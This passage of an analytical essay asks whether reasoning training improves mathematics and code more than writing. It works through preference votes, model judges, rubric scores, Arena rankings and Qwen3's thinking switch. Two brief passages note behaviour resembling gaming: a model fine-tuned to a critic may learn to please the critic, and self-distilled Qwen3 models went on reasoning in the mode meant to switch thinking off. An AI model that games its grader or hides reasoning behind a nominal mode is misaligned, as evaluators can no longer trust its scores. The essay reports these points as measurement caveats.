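If the writing score stays flat, the new model may write no better than the old one, or the judge may have missed an improvement. Missing a real improvement in writing makes β too large, while favoring the new model's style regardless of quality makes it too small.

### OpenAI's preference test

The best-known result showing no gain comes from a human preference test. OpenAI showed its human trainers pairs of anonymised responses to challenging, open-ended prompts from many fields, one response from o1-preview and one from GPT-4o, and asked which they preferred. The trainers favoured o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not favour it in some language tasks.

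OpenAI charted the win rates (the share of votes that went to o1-preview), but the text of its announcement gives no percentages and no count of trainers, prompts or votes. Other accounts agree on which tasks were weak but differ on how weak. Epoch AI describes minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing, while the news report *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* states that the evaluators preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. A win rate slightly below 50% would fit both descriptions.

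A win rate already compares the later model with the earlier one, so it replaces the gain in a difference-in-differences estimate. Subtracting the win rate for personal writing from the win rate for mathematics would give such an estimate from a single experiment, with both figures in the same unit. Subtracting a win rate from a rise in exam scores would be meaningless because their units differ.

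People who cite the vote often set it beside o1's exam results, but the trainers judged o1-preview, which gained much less:

| Test | Gain, GPT-4o to o1-preview | Gain, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +35.3 | +65.1 |
| MATH | +25.2 | +34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | +22.7 | +26.7 |
| Average | **+27.7** | **+42.1** |

Combining the writing result for o1-preview with the exam scores for o1 therefore adds about 14 points to the apparent advantage of verifiable tasks.

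The choice of voters may also have affected the results. OpenAI does not say whether people like these trainers supplied the comparisons for GPT-4o's chat training. If they did, GPT-4o had already been trained to give answers that such people prefer.

### Turning accuracy into a win rate

Exam scores and win rates can share a unit under some simple assumptions. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and a voter always prefers a good response to a bad one and tosses a coin when both are good or both are bad. Then

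win rate = 50% + ½ × (gain in the share of good responses)

On MATH, a "good" response is a correct answer. The 25.2-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview would give a win rate of only 62.6%, even if the voter never made a mistake. By the same conversion, a 55% win rate for letters would correspond to a 10-point rise in the share of good letters, which is not negligible.

Win rates can also exaggerate an improvement. If the new model's letters are always very slightly better and voters always notice, the new model wins 100% of the votes. A win rate reflects how consistently one model beats another, but it is a poor measure of the size of the improvement.

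The o1 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, compares AI arguments with human ones instead of comparing o1 directly with the earlier model. People rated the persuasiveness of short arguments, and those from GPT-4o and the o1 models each had roughly an 80–90% chance of beating a human's. These results show no clear gain, but the range is wide enough that there could be one. A rise from 80% to 90% would be a log-odds gain of 0.81, larger than o1's gain over GPT-4o on MathVista or MMLU.

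### Noisy votes and easy prompts

Voters do make mistakes, and they probably make more of them with letters than with mathematics. Suppose the new model's response really is better in 70% of pairs, and each voter picks the better response with probability r. Then

observed win rate = 50% + (2r − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

If the new model gives the better answer 70% of the time in both mathematics and letter writing, its share of the vote still depends on how often voters recognize the better answer. If they recognize the better mathematical solution 90% of the time, the new model wins 66% of the votes. If they recognize the better letter only 60% of the time, it wins 54%. The 12-point difference in favour of mathematics comes entirely from how well voters judge each task.

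Noise also raises the number of votes needed. About 40 independent votes can distinguish 66% from 50% at the usual 95% level, but distinguishing 54% from 50% takes about 600. With 200 votes on letters, a researcher would probably report no significant preference.

Easy prompts have much the same effect. If both models reply well to 80% of requests, voters can only choose between those replies at random, and a 70% win rate on the other 20% becomes 54% overall. OpenAI was therefore sensible to use challenging prompts, although even a carefully chosen request for a personal letter may leave little room for improvement.

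### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

A more recent experiment, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), reports the figures that OpenAI left out. It compares short stories by DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and by GPT-4o and GPT-5, a later OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers collected 20 story premises and had both models in each pair write a story from each. They tested GPT-5 twice, once letting it decide how long to reason and once at its high reasoning setting. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read all 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. For each pair, they had to choose one story overall and one for each of five qualities, including empathy and engagement. A panel of language models also rated every story.

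| Pair | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the model judge favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 against V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% | 95% |
| GPT-5 (automatic) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% | 100% |

Readers' overall preferences did not clearly differ from 50% in any comparison. R1 and V3 have the same base model, so comparing them gives better evidence about reasoning training than the GPT comparisons do. Readers slightly preferred V3 to R1, but the study could not reliably detect an advantage of less than about 13 points for a single pair of models. The interval for R1 includes both a modest gain and a large loss.

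The result also depended on the question asked. R1 won 61.4% of the votes for provoking emotion, with an interval that just excludes 50%, but only 39.3% for engagement. With six questions, one such result could easily occur by chance. Still, a researcher who asked only about emotion would have reported that reasoning training improved the stories.

Any two readers chose the same story overall in 51.9% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. In the noise formula, two readers who each recognize the better story with probability r agree in a share r² + (1 − r)² of cases, so agreement of 51.9% implies that r is about 60%. Correcting for that much noise makes the true preferences look much stronger than the observed ones, but it raises GPT-5's win rate from 62.9% to 116%, which is impossible.

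The correction fails because it assumes that one story in each pair is better and that a reader who chooses the other is mistaken. The study's explanation is that the readers wanted different things from a story. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%. For six of the seven readers, at least one of the five qualities matched their overall choices fairly well, which random voting would not produce. All seven also agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better.

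If readers differ in taste, a result near 50% is the correct average for those readers, not a real improvement hidden by error. More votes from the same readers would not change it much, but adding readers might, because seven students at one university are a small sample of tastes. A researcher can partly separate error from taste by showing a reader the same pair again after a delay. A careless reader will often change their vote, while a reader with unusual taste will tend to repeat it.

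### Length and style

Some voters favour longer responses regardless of content. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and the new model's response is longer in 80% of pairs. The new model then wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the votes without writing any better. Headings and bullet points could have a similar effect when people ask for advice.

In the story experiment, R1's stories were on average 95 words longer than V3's, but story length did not predict which story readers preferred. Readers did tend to choose the story with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.59). GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, so part of its lead may be due to style.

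To control for length, a researcher can compare only responses of similar length or add the difference in length to the regression. This removes an unfair advantage if the extra words are padding. But if a model uses them to develop a character, the adjustment removes some of the real gain. Adjusting for sentence length has the same problem, since writing short sentences may be part of writing well. It is best to report the win rate with and without the adjustment, and to treat the gap between the two as uncertainty about what counts as better writing.

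### Model judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so most published writing scores come from model judges. Those scores can differ greatly from readers' votes. In the story experiment, the model judge favoured the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes.

The researchers had tested several language models as judges against human ratings of 97 older stories and used the best one for each quality. The chosen models' ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the readers' average, which is respectable for fiction. But the older collection included stories by much weaker models, so some stories were much better than others, and judges that can rank a good story above a poor one may be less reliable at choosing between two competent ones.

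The judge rated each story separately from 1 to 5. The reasoning models led by an average of only 0.41 points, but so consistently that their win rate was nearly 100%. Short sentences explain part of the lead, since the judge also rated them higher, but not all of it. The DeepSeek stories barely differed in sentence length, and the judge still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. Most of the judging models came out before reasoning models did, so they are unlikely to have learned the preference from reasoning models' outputs.

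Other studies of creative writing also give reason for caution about model judges. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared three ways of using them with people's rankings of marketing ideas and found weak, inconsistent correlations, with different biases in each. Training a judge for the purpose does not remove the problem. The reward model in *LitBench* (2025), trained on preferences from Reddit, disagreed with readers about 40% of the time when tested on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

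These biases affect the earlier estimate of a 23-point contrast for V3 and R1. If the whole 12.2-point average rise on the two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, came from the GPT-4 judge's bias, the contrast would be about 35 points. It would be larger still if readers actually liked R1's writing less than V3's. The 35-point figure is an extreme case rather than a corrected estimate, because the two tests contain many requests besides stories and R1's last stage of training rewarded helpful answers. Noise in human votes tends to hide gains in writing, which inflates β, while judges biased toward reasoning models show gains that aren't real, which shrinks it.

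o1-preview's results fit this pattern. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, which gives ArenaHard results for 500 prompts judged by GPT-4, o1-preview averages 0.775 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o averages 0.668. First place goes to o1-mini, the smaller model that did so badly on little-known facts. OpenAI optimized o1-mini for programming and technical subjects, so its lead suggests either that many of the prompts are technical or that the judge likes the o1 models' style. In neither case is it good evidence about letters.

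### Scores out of ten

Some benchmarks score responses against a rubric instead of only judging which response is better. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to fiction. For each task, a language model writes five criteria, and a small critic model trained for the purpose scores the response on each from one to ten. Wu and colleagues report that this method agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 59% and 65% for two versions with fixed criteria.

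The version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT effectively tied with o1-preview, at 8.16 to 8.15, while R1 scored 8.55 to V3's 7.95. The gap between R1 and V3 was wider in literature and art, at 8.6 to 7.8, although readers in the 2026 story experiment did not prefer R1.

Small differences on this scale are hard to interpret. Eleven of the twelve general-purpose models scored between 7.0 and 8.6. A Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters scored 7.43, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7.71. Either the small model writes almost as well as the large one, or the critic's scores don't reflect much of the difference in quality.

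The critic's scores are also easy to raise without reasoning training. Wu and colleagues used the critic to select 12,000 training examples and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on them. The model's score rose from 7.43 to 8.49, just below R1's. That 1.06-point gain is larger than the 0.60-point gap between V3 and R1. Wu and colleagues regard the gain as evidence that the critic recognizes good writing, but it could equally mean that the model learned to write whatever the critic scores highly.

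Scores also vary between studies. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), GPT-4o scored 75.5 out of 100 on WritingBench and o1-preview scored 68.6, with GPT-4o ahead in all six domains. The models had tied in the earlier study. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o or of the scoring method, but either way a reader could cite the same benchmark as evidence for "no change" or "clearly worse."

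Epoch AI cites a benchmark by Lech Mazur as an example of a writing test with little gain, having found that reasoning models barely improved on the trend of earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page, each model writes 500 stories of about 400–500 words, and every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven model judges then answer 16 questions about each story, and the score is the average on a scale from 0 to 10.

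The lack of a rise is surprising. Mazur describes the aim of *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark* as testing how well models incorporate the required elements. This is partly a planning problem, so reasoning beforehand ought to help models fit ten elements into 400 words. If model judges also favour reasoning models' style, as in the story experiment, that was a second reason to expect a rise. The result is therefore decent evidence of a small effect, unless the earlier models already included nearly every element and the judges gave most competent stories similar marks.

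Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has frozen its data at August 2025, when it covered 50 models. Later versions have judges compare stories in pairs, so a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool and can change even when its stories haven't. Such ratings can rank models released at the same time, but they are awkward for measuring gains over time.

HealthBench grades health advice against rubrics. If most of the marks are for medical facts, a model's score could rise because it reasons better about symptoms, even if its explanations are no clearer or kinder. A researcher using such a test to measure open-ended work would have to separate the marks for facts from the marks for communication.

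### Ideas and prose

AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, produced a different ranking from the story tests. Epoch AI reports that o1, two settings of o3-mini (a smaller OpenAI reasoning model) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on it than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI chat model with a reputation for good writing. GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute, so extra compute is unlikely to explain the reasoning models' lead.

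The order changes when people vote on writing. Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors choose the better of two responses from unnamed models. In its creative-writing ranking of 22 November (Arena, 2026), GPT-4.5 was 71st and o1 was 152nd. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 61st, was ahead of GPT-4.5 on both measures. Thinking of original answers and writing attractive prose seem to be partly separate skills, and reasoning training may help more with the first. Using AidanBench as the only open-ended test would give a smaller β than using Arena's votes.

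Arena's overall ranking is a poor substitute for its writing category. Shortly after o1-preview was released in September 2024, Scale AI reported that the model had the top overall rating, with 1,355 points to 1,324 for the latest GPT-4o. Under the Elo formula, that lead implies winning about 54% of the votes between the two. According to The Decoder, the o1 models had just under 3,000 votes each and did especially well in mathematics, complex prompts and programming. If a third of the prompts were of these kinds and o1-preview won 62% of those votes, it would have needed only half of the remaining votes to reach 54% overall.

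At least one language test showed a gain. On Scale AI's Spanish test, o1-preview came first, ahead of the May 2024 GPT-4o. The test covered advice on daily life and culturally specific topics as well as technical help.

### Writing rankings in late 2026

By late 2026 reasoning models led the writing rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first in Arena's creative-writing category with 1,525 points, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521. The top 13 entries all ran at settings labelled "high", "xhigh" or "max". First place was 43 points ahead of 15th, which corresponds to winning about 56% of the votes between the two. The order at the top therefore reflects fairly slight preferences.

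The lead does not show that reasoning training caused the improvement. These models are much newer than GPT-4.5 and differ from it in many ways. Chat and reasoning models of about the same date make a fairer comparison:

| Chat model | Rank | Reasoning model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 203 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 190 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 160 |
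| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 92 | o3 (April 2025) | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 135 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 154 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 166 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 138 | GPT-5 (high) | 163 |

The reasoning model ranks higher in the two earliest pairs and lower in the other four. A gap of 30 places in rank may reflect only a small difference in ratings where many models are rated similarly. But a researcher could find a gain in writing with one pair and a loss with a pair from the same company a few months later.

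GPT-4o's improvement suggests why. It climbed 111 places between its May 2024 and March 2025 versions, while o1-preview ranks only 34 places above the May version. OpenAI sold both GPT-4o versions as chat models. The later one may have learned from reasoning models' outputs, but the size of the rise suggests that a developer can improve a chat model's writing considerably by other means.

Differences between versions of GPT-4o also help explain a disagreement about GPT-5. Many users complained that GPT-5 sounded colder than GPT-4o, yet readers in the blind story experiment gave GPT-5 about 60% of their votes. On Arena, GPT-5 at its high setting ranks above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o but 71 places below the March 2025 version. Users who missed GPT-4o in ChatGPT were probably comparing GPT-5 with a late version. They may also have cared more about conversation than about short stories.

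Later models in the GPT-5 series did not improve steadily. At the high setting, GPT-5.1 ranks 83rd and its successor GPT-5.2 ranks 145th. Anthropic and Google each hold seven of the top 15 places, Meta holds one, and OpenAI holds none. All four companies build reasoning models, so differences in their models' writing must also depend on other things, such as preference data or how much each company cares about prose.

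## Separating the training from the longer thinking

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor both in its training and in how much it writes before it answers. Suppose reasoning training only made a model write several pages of working before every response. Its mathematics scores would probably rise, because long calculations are easier when written out, while the letters it writes might hardly change. The gap between the domains would then come entirely from where written working helps, but β would be large, and checkable rewards would seem to have worked best on checkable tasks.

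### Three scores instead of two

Some reasoning models have a switch for their thinking mode, which gives a third score between the old model's and the new one's:

total gain = (new model, thinking off − old model) + (new model, thinking on − new model, thinking off)

The first bracket roughly measures the effect of training, and the second the effect of longer thinking. A researcher who calculates both brackets for verifiable tasks and again for open-ended tasks can split β into the same two parts.

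The split depends on a fourth score that is usually missing, that of the old model when it thinks for just as long. Here are invented scores for a mathematics test:

| | Short response | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40 | 45 |
| After reasoning training | 50 | 70 |

The three-way comparison uses scores of 40, 50 and 70, so it attributes 10 points to training and 20 to longer thinking. But longer thinking raises the untrained model's score by only 5 points, from 40 to 45. The other 15 points require both, because training makes long thinking more useful. Training therefore adds 10 points when the model thinks briefly and 25 when it thinks at length. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports either one as "the effect of training" should state the thinking length at which it applies.

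### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

Epoch AI made the three-way comparison with Anthropic's models, using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the old model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new one, first with thinking off and then with three different thinking budgets. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally when measured as compute-equivalent gain, the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. These gains multiply, so if the whole improvement was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute, each step was equivalent to about a 3.2-fold increase.

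Even with thinking off, however, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, and turning thinking on multiplied that by a further 10 to 20. Some of the half credited to training may therefore also come from writing more.

A rough correction assumes that each doubling of output length brings the same proportional gain. At the middle of both ranges, thinking makes the output 15 times as long and is worth 3.2 times more compute. At that rate, the earlier 2.5-fold increase in length would be worth about 1.5 times more compute, leaving 2.1 for training at equal length. Length then accounts for about two thirds of the total gain instead of half. The ends of Epoch AI's ranges give shares from 62% to 74%.

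Both versions of the split also assume that 3.5 and 3.7 differ only in reasoning training, which is uncertain. If Anthropic changed anything else, the first step includes those improvements too, and reasoning training contributed even less at equal length. The tests covered only mathematics and science, so they split the gain on verifiable tasks but provide no matching figure for writing to subtract from it.

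### Qwen3-32B by stage and by mode

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published scores that cover both kinds of task. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, went through four stages after pretraining:

1. The team fine-tuned it on long worked solutions to problems with known answers or test cases.
2. In the reasoning stage, it applied reinforcement learning to problems with a checker, mainly in mathematics and code. There were only 3,995 of them.
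3. In the fusion stage, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture of responses with and without thinking, so that users could switch between the two.
4. In the general stage, it applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, using rules for some rewards and language models for others. For open-ended requests, the reward came from a model trained on human preferences.

The table gives scores after the last three stages.

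| Test | Reasoning stage, on | Fusion stage, on | Fusion stage, off | General stage, on | General stage, off | Final gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 | **+50.4** |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 | **+34.4** |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 | **+1.8** |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 92.8 | **+1.0** |

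The last column compares the same parameters with and without thinking, so differences in training cannot explain the gains. The average gain on mathematics and code is still 41 points larger than the gain on ArenaHard. The contrast between V3 and R1 nearly disappeared when measured as a share of errors removed, but this one does not. Thinking removed 73% of the errors on AIME, 50% on LiveCodeBench and 14% on ArenaHard.

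The figure for code is probably too high. With thinking off, the team used LiveCodeBench's official prompt, which tells the model to return only the program. With thinking on, the team removed that instruction. The model without thinking was therefore not allowed to write out any reasoning before the program, whereas a chat model in ordinary use could have written a plan first.

Whether a test has an answer key doesn't predict how much thinking helps. A program can mark IF-Eval as easily as AIME, yet thinking hardly changed the IF-Eval score. Thinking raised the score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from 29.2 to 88.8, but on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, it raised the score only from 70.9 to 73.7. On the team's own test of creative writing to a required length, thinking lowered the score from 87.3 to 73.5, even though a program can easily check length.

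Writing scores rose a little with thinking on. All eight Qwen3 models gained between 2 and 11 points on Creative Writing v3, an automatically scored test. Part of the gain may come from the same bias toward reasoning models that the model judge showed in the story experiment.

### Falling scores in mathematics and code

Reading the table from left to right compares stages of training in the same mode. With thinking on, AIME scores fell by 2.4 points between the reasoning stage and the end of training, and LiveCodeBench fell by 2.7, while ArenaHard rose by 7.0 and IF-Eval by 12.0. The Qwen Team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems, and says it accepted this to make the model more versatile.

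The fall on AIME is less than one of the test's 30 problems, so it could be chance. Still, the contrast between the verifiable tests (AIME and LiveCodeBench) and ArenaHard over these two stages is about −10, and it was also negative in R1's last stage. Thinking mode was on throughout, so it cannot explain this contrast, which probably comes from what the team rewarded or put in the fine-tuning data.

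During the reasoning stage of training for Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the family, its AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps of reinforcement learning. The model had already learned to write long solutions before these steps began, so a switch from short responses to long ones can't fully explain the gain. But the solutions may still have grown longer, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not give their length before and after.

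### Adding the older model

The same report has scores for Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier chat model of the same size, which completes the three-way comparison:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 81.4 | +12.2 | +50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.4 | 31.3 | 65.7 | +4.9 | +34.4 |
| ArenaHard | 74.5 | 92.8 | 93.8 | +18.3 | +1.0 |
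| Creative Writing v3 | 54.6 | 78.3 | 81.0 | +23.7 | +2.7 |
| Contrast | | | | **−12** | **+41** |

The open-ended tests gained more than the verifiable ones in the first step, and the whole advantage of mathematics and code appeared when the thinking was switched on. A researcher with only the first and third columns of scores would see verifiable tests gaining about 28 points more than open-ended ones, and might attribute that difference to the answer keys.

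The −12 does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the pair fails most of the checklist for choosing models. Qwen3 was pretrained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, and its later training included preference-based rewards and selected examples of creative writing. The second step has none of these problems.

### Two siblings from July 2025

Three months after releasing Qwen3, Alibaba replaced the switchable version of its largest model with two separate ones, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. Only the Thinking model produces a separate block of thinking, and it always does so. The scores below come from Qwen's model cards, the pages published alongside each model. The last column gives the gain from switching thinking on in the earlier switchable model.

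| Test | Instruct | Thinking | Difference | Earlier version, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.3 | 92.3 | +22.0 | +56.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | 55.4 | 83.9 | +28.5 | +52.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.8 | 74.1 | +22.3 | +22.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | +0.5 | +9.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 87.5 | 86.1 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| WritingBench | 85.2 | 88.3 | +3.1 | +3.3 |
| Contrast | | | **+24** | **+38** |

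The siblings differ by about 24 points, almost the same as the 23-point gap between V3 and R1, but the similarity alone does not make this a second measurement of what reasoning training does. Visitors to Arena also ranked the Thinking model slightly below its sibling for creative writing, so the use of model judges alone does not explain the small differences on the open-ended tests.

But the comparison mostly measures the effect of longer thinking. Both models are updates of Qwen3-235B, which had already been through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and neither model card describes the training that followed. The Instruct model's score of 70.3 on AIME 2025 suggests that it was trained a good deal more on mathematics. On the same card, the earlier version scored 24.7 with thinking off, GPT-4o scored 26.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 33.9 without thinking. If both updated models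 had this extra training, subtracting one score from the other removes most of its effect and leaves the effect of thinking at length.

The test conditions widened the gap further. Qwen let the Thinking model write up to 81,920 tokens on reasoning and coding tasks, which are exactly the tests in the verifiable group, and 32,768 on everything else. For the Instruct model, it recommends 16,384 tokens for most queries. Giving some tasks a higher limit may be sensible, since a short story needs less planning, but it means the thinking length allowed differed by domain as well as by model.

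The Instruct model's own gains complicate the comparison. Between the earlier version with thinking off and the July model, scores rose by 45.6 points on AIME 2025, 45.4 on HMMT and 18.9 on LiveCodeBench. They rose by 27.2 on Arena-Hard v2 and by 7.1 and 8.2 on the two writing tests. The average gain was about 22 points larger on the three math and coding tests than on the other three. Thinking was nominally off in both versions, so this difference looks like an effect of training alone.

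### When "off" is not off

A "non-thinking" model can still reason in its visible response. On the Instruct model's card, Qwen recommends prompting it to reason step by step on mathematics problems. If the July model writes much longer solutions than the earlier version did, some of those 22 points come from length. Qwen has not published the lengths, so nobody can separate the effect of training from the effect of longer solutions.

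In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, where it averaged 63.1 with thinking on and 19.3 with it off. They then trained the model, with thinking off, to imitate a copy of itself that had thinking on. In the most successful version, its average with thinking off rose to 44.6. When the copy also had thinking off, the average stayed at about 20.

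After training, the model was still thinking in the mode that was supposed to turn thinking off. Across the Qwen3 models that Adhinarta and colleagues trained in this way, responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long. Up to 70% of them contained a marker that closes a block of thinking, though none had been opened. The models reasoned to an answer before that marker and wrote out a clean solution after it. Anyone who assumed that thinking was off would have mistakenly attributed the 25-point gain to better mathematics in short responses.

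A comparison with thinking off needs the average response length for each model and domain, as well as a search for stray markers. It is better still to compare the models at several matched lengths. Qwen3 allows this by letting the tester set a thinking budget. When the thinking reaches a set number of tokens, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The tester can then plot score against length. If the tester can do the same with the model from before reasoning training, the vertical gap between the two curves is the effect of training at each length. The Qwen Team published curves for one model on four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, and all of them rise steadily. It published none for writing, where a flat curve would be the most direct evidence that longer thinking does not help.

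### Prompting before reasoning models

Well before o1, researchers could make a language model think for longer by telling it to reason step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They compared its score with the score the same model got when told to answer immediately. As with Qwen3's switch, both scores come from the same parameters, but most of these comparisons used models that had not been through reasoning training.

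In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of the two kinds of prompt from 110 papers, which they found by searching 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. Reasoning step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. The average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9 across those three categories, and from 56.1 to 56.8 across all other tasks. The gain was therefore 10.7 points larger in the three categories, without any change in training.

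Published results may favour methods that worked, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. These showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K's school arithmetic and little or none on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the response. (An equals sign in the response partly reflects what the model chose to do, so this is a looser test than sorting by question alone.)

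Most of the tests without a gain were multiple-choice, so a program can mark them as reliably as it marks arithmetic. But they don't necessarily involve any calculation to write out. For example, one question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. This is evidence that gains from thinking, at least, depend on multi-step deduction rather than on whether answers can be checked.

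Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan as a short program or a set of logical statements, then either give the answer at once, work through the plan step by step, or pass it to software that executed it. For many models and tests, having a plan brought only a small part of the gain. Most came from working through the steps, which the software usually did better than the models. Written reasoning is useful largely as a place to keep intermediate results, so it should help less with tasks that have none, such as writing a letter of condolence.

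They had less evidence on open-ended work, since few researchers use chain-of-thought prompts for long responses. In their one test of such work, models planned a response before writing it, and a model judge saw only the finished response. The improvement was mild, even though the requests included mathematics and other reasoning problems. A plan written on request may be a weak form of thinking.

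### How much credit the reward deserves

If thinking helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks before reasoning training was common, finding the same pattern in o1 or R1 is poor evidence that checkable rewards caused it. Any training that made models think longer could have produced a similar difference between domains. However, Sprague and colleagues note that chat training had already encouraged the models of 2024 to reason step by step, and Llama 3.1 did so by default on reasoning problems. If the examples in that earlier training were mostly mathematical, some of the pattern may come from them.

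The reward may still help explain the size of the gains. Prompting added 12.3 points in mathematics on average, while Qwen3-32B's thinking mode added 50.4 on AIME. The tests and models are too different for a direct comparison, but training probably made long thinking much more productive, and developers could train for so long because a program could check the answers. If so, models became good at thinking because answers could be checked, but whether thinking helps with a particular task depends on the task's structure. Training with an answer key on a task that takes few steps would then bring little benefit through longer thinking, though the practice could still help in other ways.

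Qwen3-32B's general stage allows a rough comparison of different rewards when longer thinking has little effect. The Qwen Team used rules to reward instruction following (tested by IF-Eval) and a learned reward model for open-ended requests (tested by ArenaHard). The final scores on both tests were almost the same with thinking on or off. With thinking off, this stage raised IF-Eval by 4.8 points and ArenaHard by 4.3, but ArenaHard gained more in log-odds (0.52, against 0.31 for IF-Eval). The checkable reward therefore had no clear advantage on these two tests, though the team did not disclose how much training each kind of task received, and a model judge that resembles the reward model could have inflated the ArenaHard score.

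## Checking earlier trends and changes in pretraining

Even when two models use equal thinking time, part of β may reflect an older trend, because mathematics scores may have been rising faster than writing scores before anyone released a reasoning model. A researcher can test for this by checking whether earlier upgrades raised scores equally across domains.

### One step back

The check repeats the double subtraction on two chat models older than o1-preview. GPT-4 and GPT-4o would do, or Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. The tests have to be the same versions as at the reasoning step, with the same prompts and the same scale. The researcher then removes the older trend:

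adjusted β = contrast at reasoning step − contrast at earlier step × (length of reasoning step ÷ length of earlier step)

The ratio matters because a longer gap between releases gives a trend more time to build up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview in September 2024, so the earlier step lasted 14 months and the reasoning step lasted four. Suppose mathematics gained 14 points more than writing in the earlier step and 20 points more in the reasoning step (invented figures). At one point a month, the older trend accounts for 4 of the 20 points, leaving 16. Subtracting all 14 points, without adjusting for the shorter gap, would leave only 6.

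One published measurement of an earlier contrast uses many models instead of a single pair. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, and fitted this equation to each test:

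accuracy = α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × newer + chance level + error

The variable "newer" is 1 for the later group, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. This lead was 19 points on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and 7 points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The lead was therefore 12 points larger in mathematics, in a sample that contained only base models.

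Between GPT-4o and o1, scores rose by 34.5 points on MATH and 2.8 on MMLU, a difference of about 32 points. Subtracting 12 points for the older trend leaves about 20. This estimate is rough because MATH is harder than GSM8K, the two groups of base models are not a fixed number of months apart, and θ excludes any gain from using more compute. Neither comparison includes writing. Still, the 12-point difference in the older trend shows that gains can vary considerably between domains without reasoning training.

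Epoch AI's tests show no such change between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Both versions scored about 49% on GPQA Diamond and on the hardest MATH problems. But they were released only three months apart, and both tests have answer keys.

If the earlier contrast, adjusted for time, is as large as the later one, there is no evidence that reasoning training widened the gap. If the earlier contrast is close to zero, the parallel trends assumption becomes more believable, but, as with V3 and R1, a few tests can easily miss a real difference.

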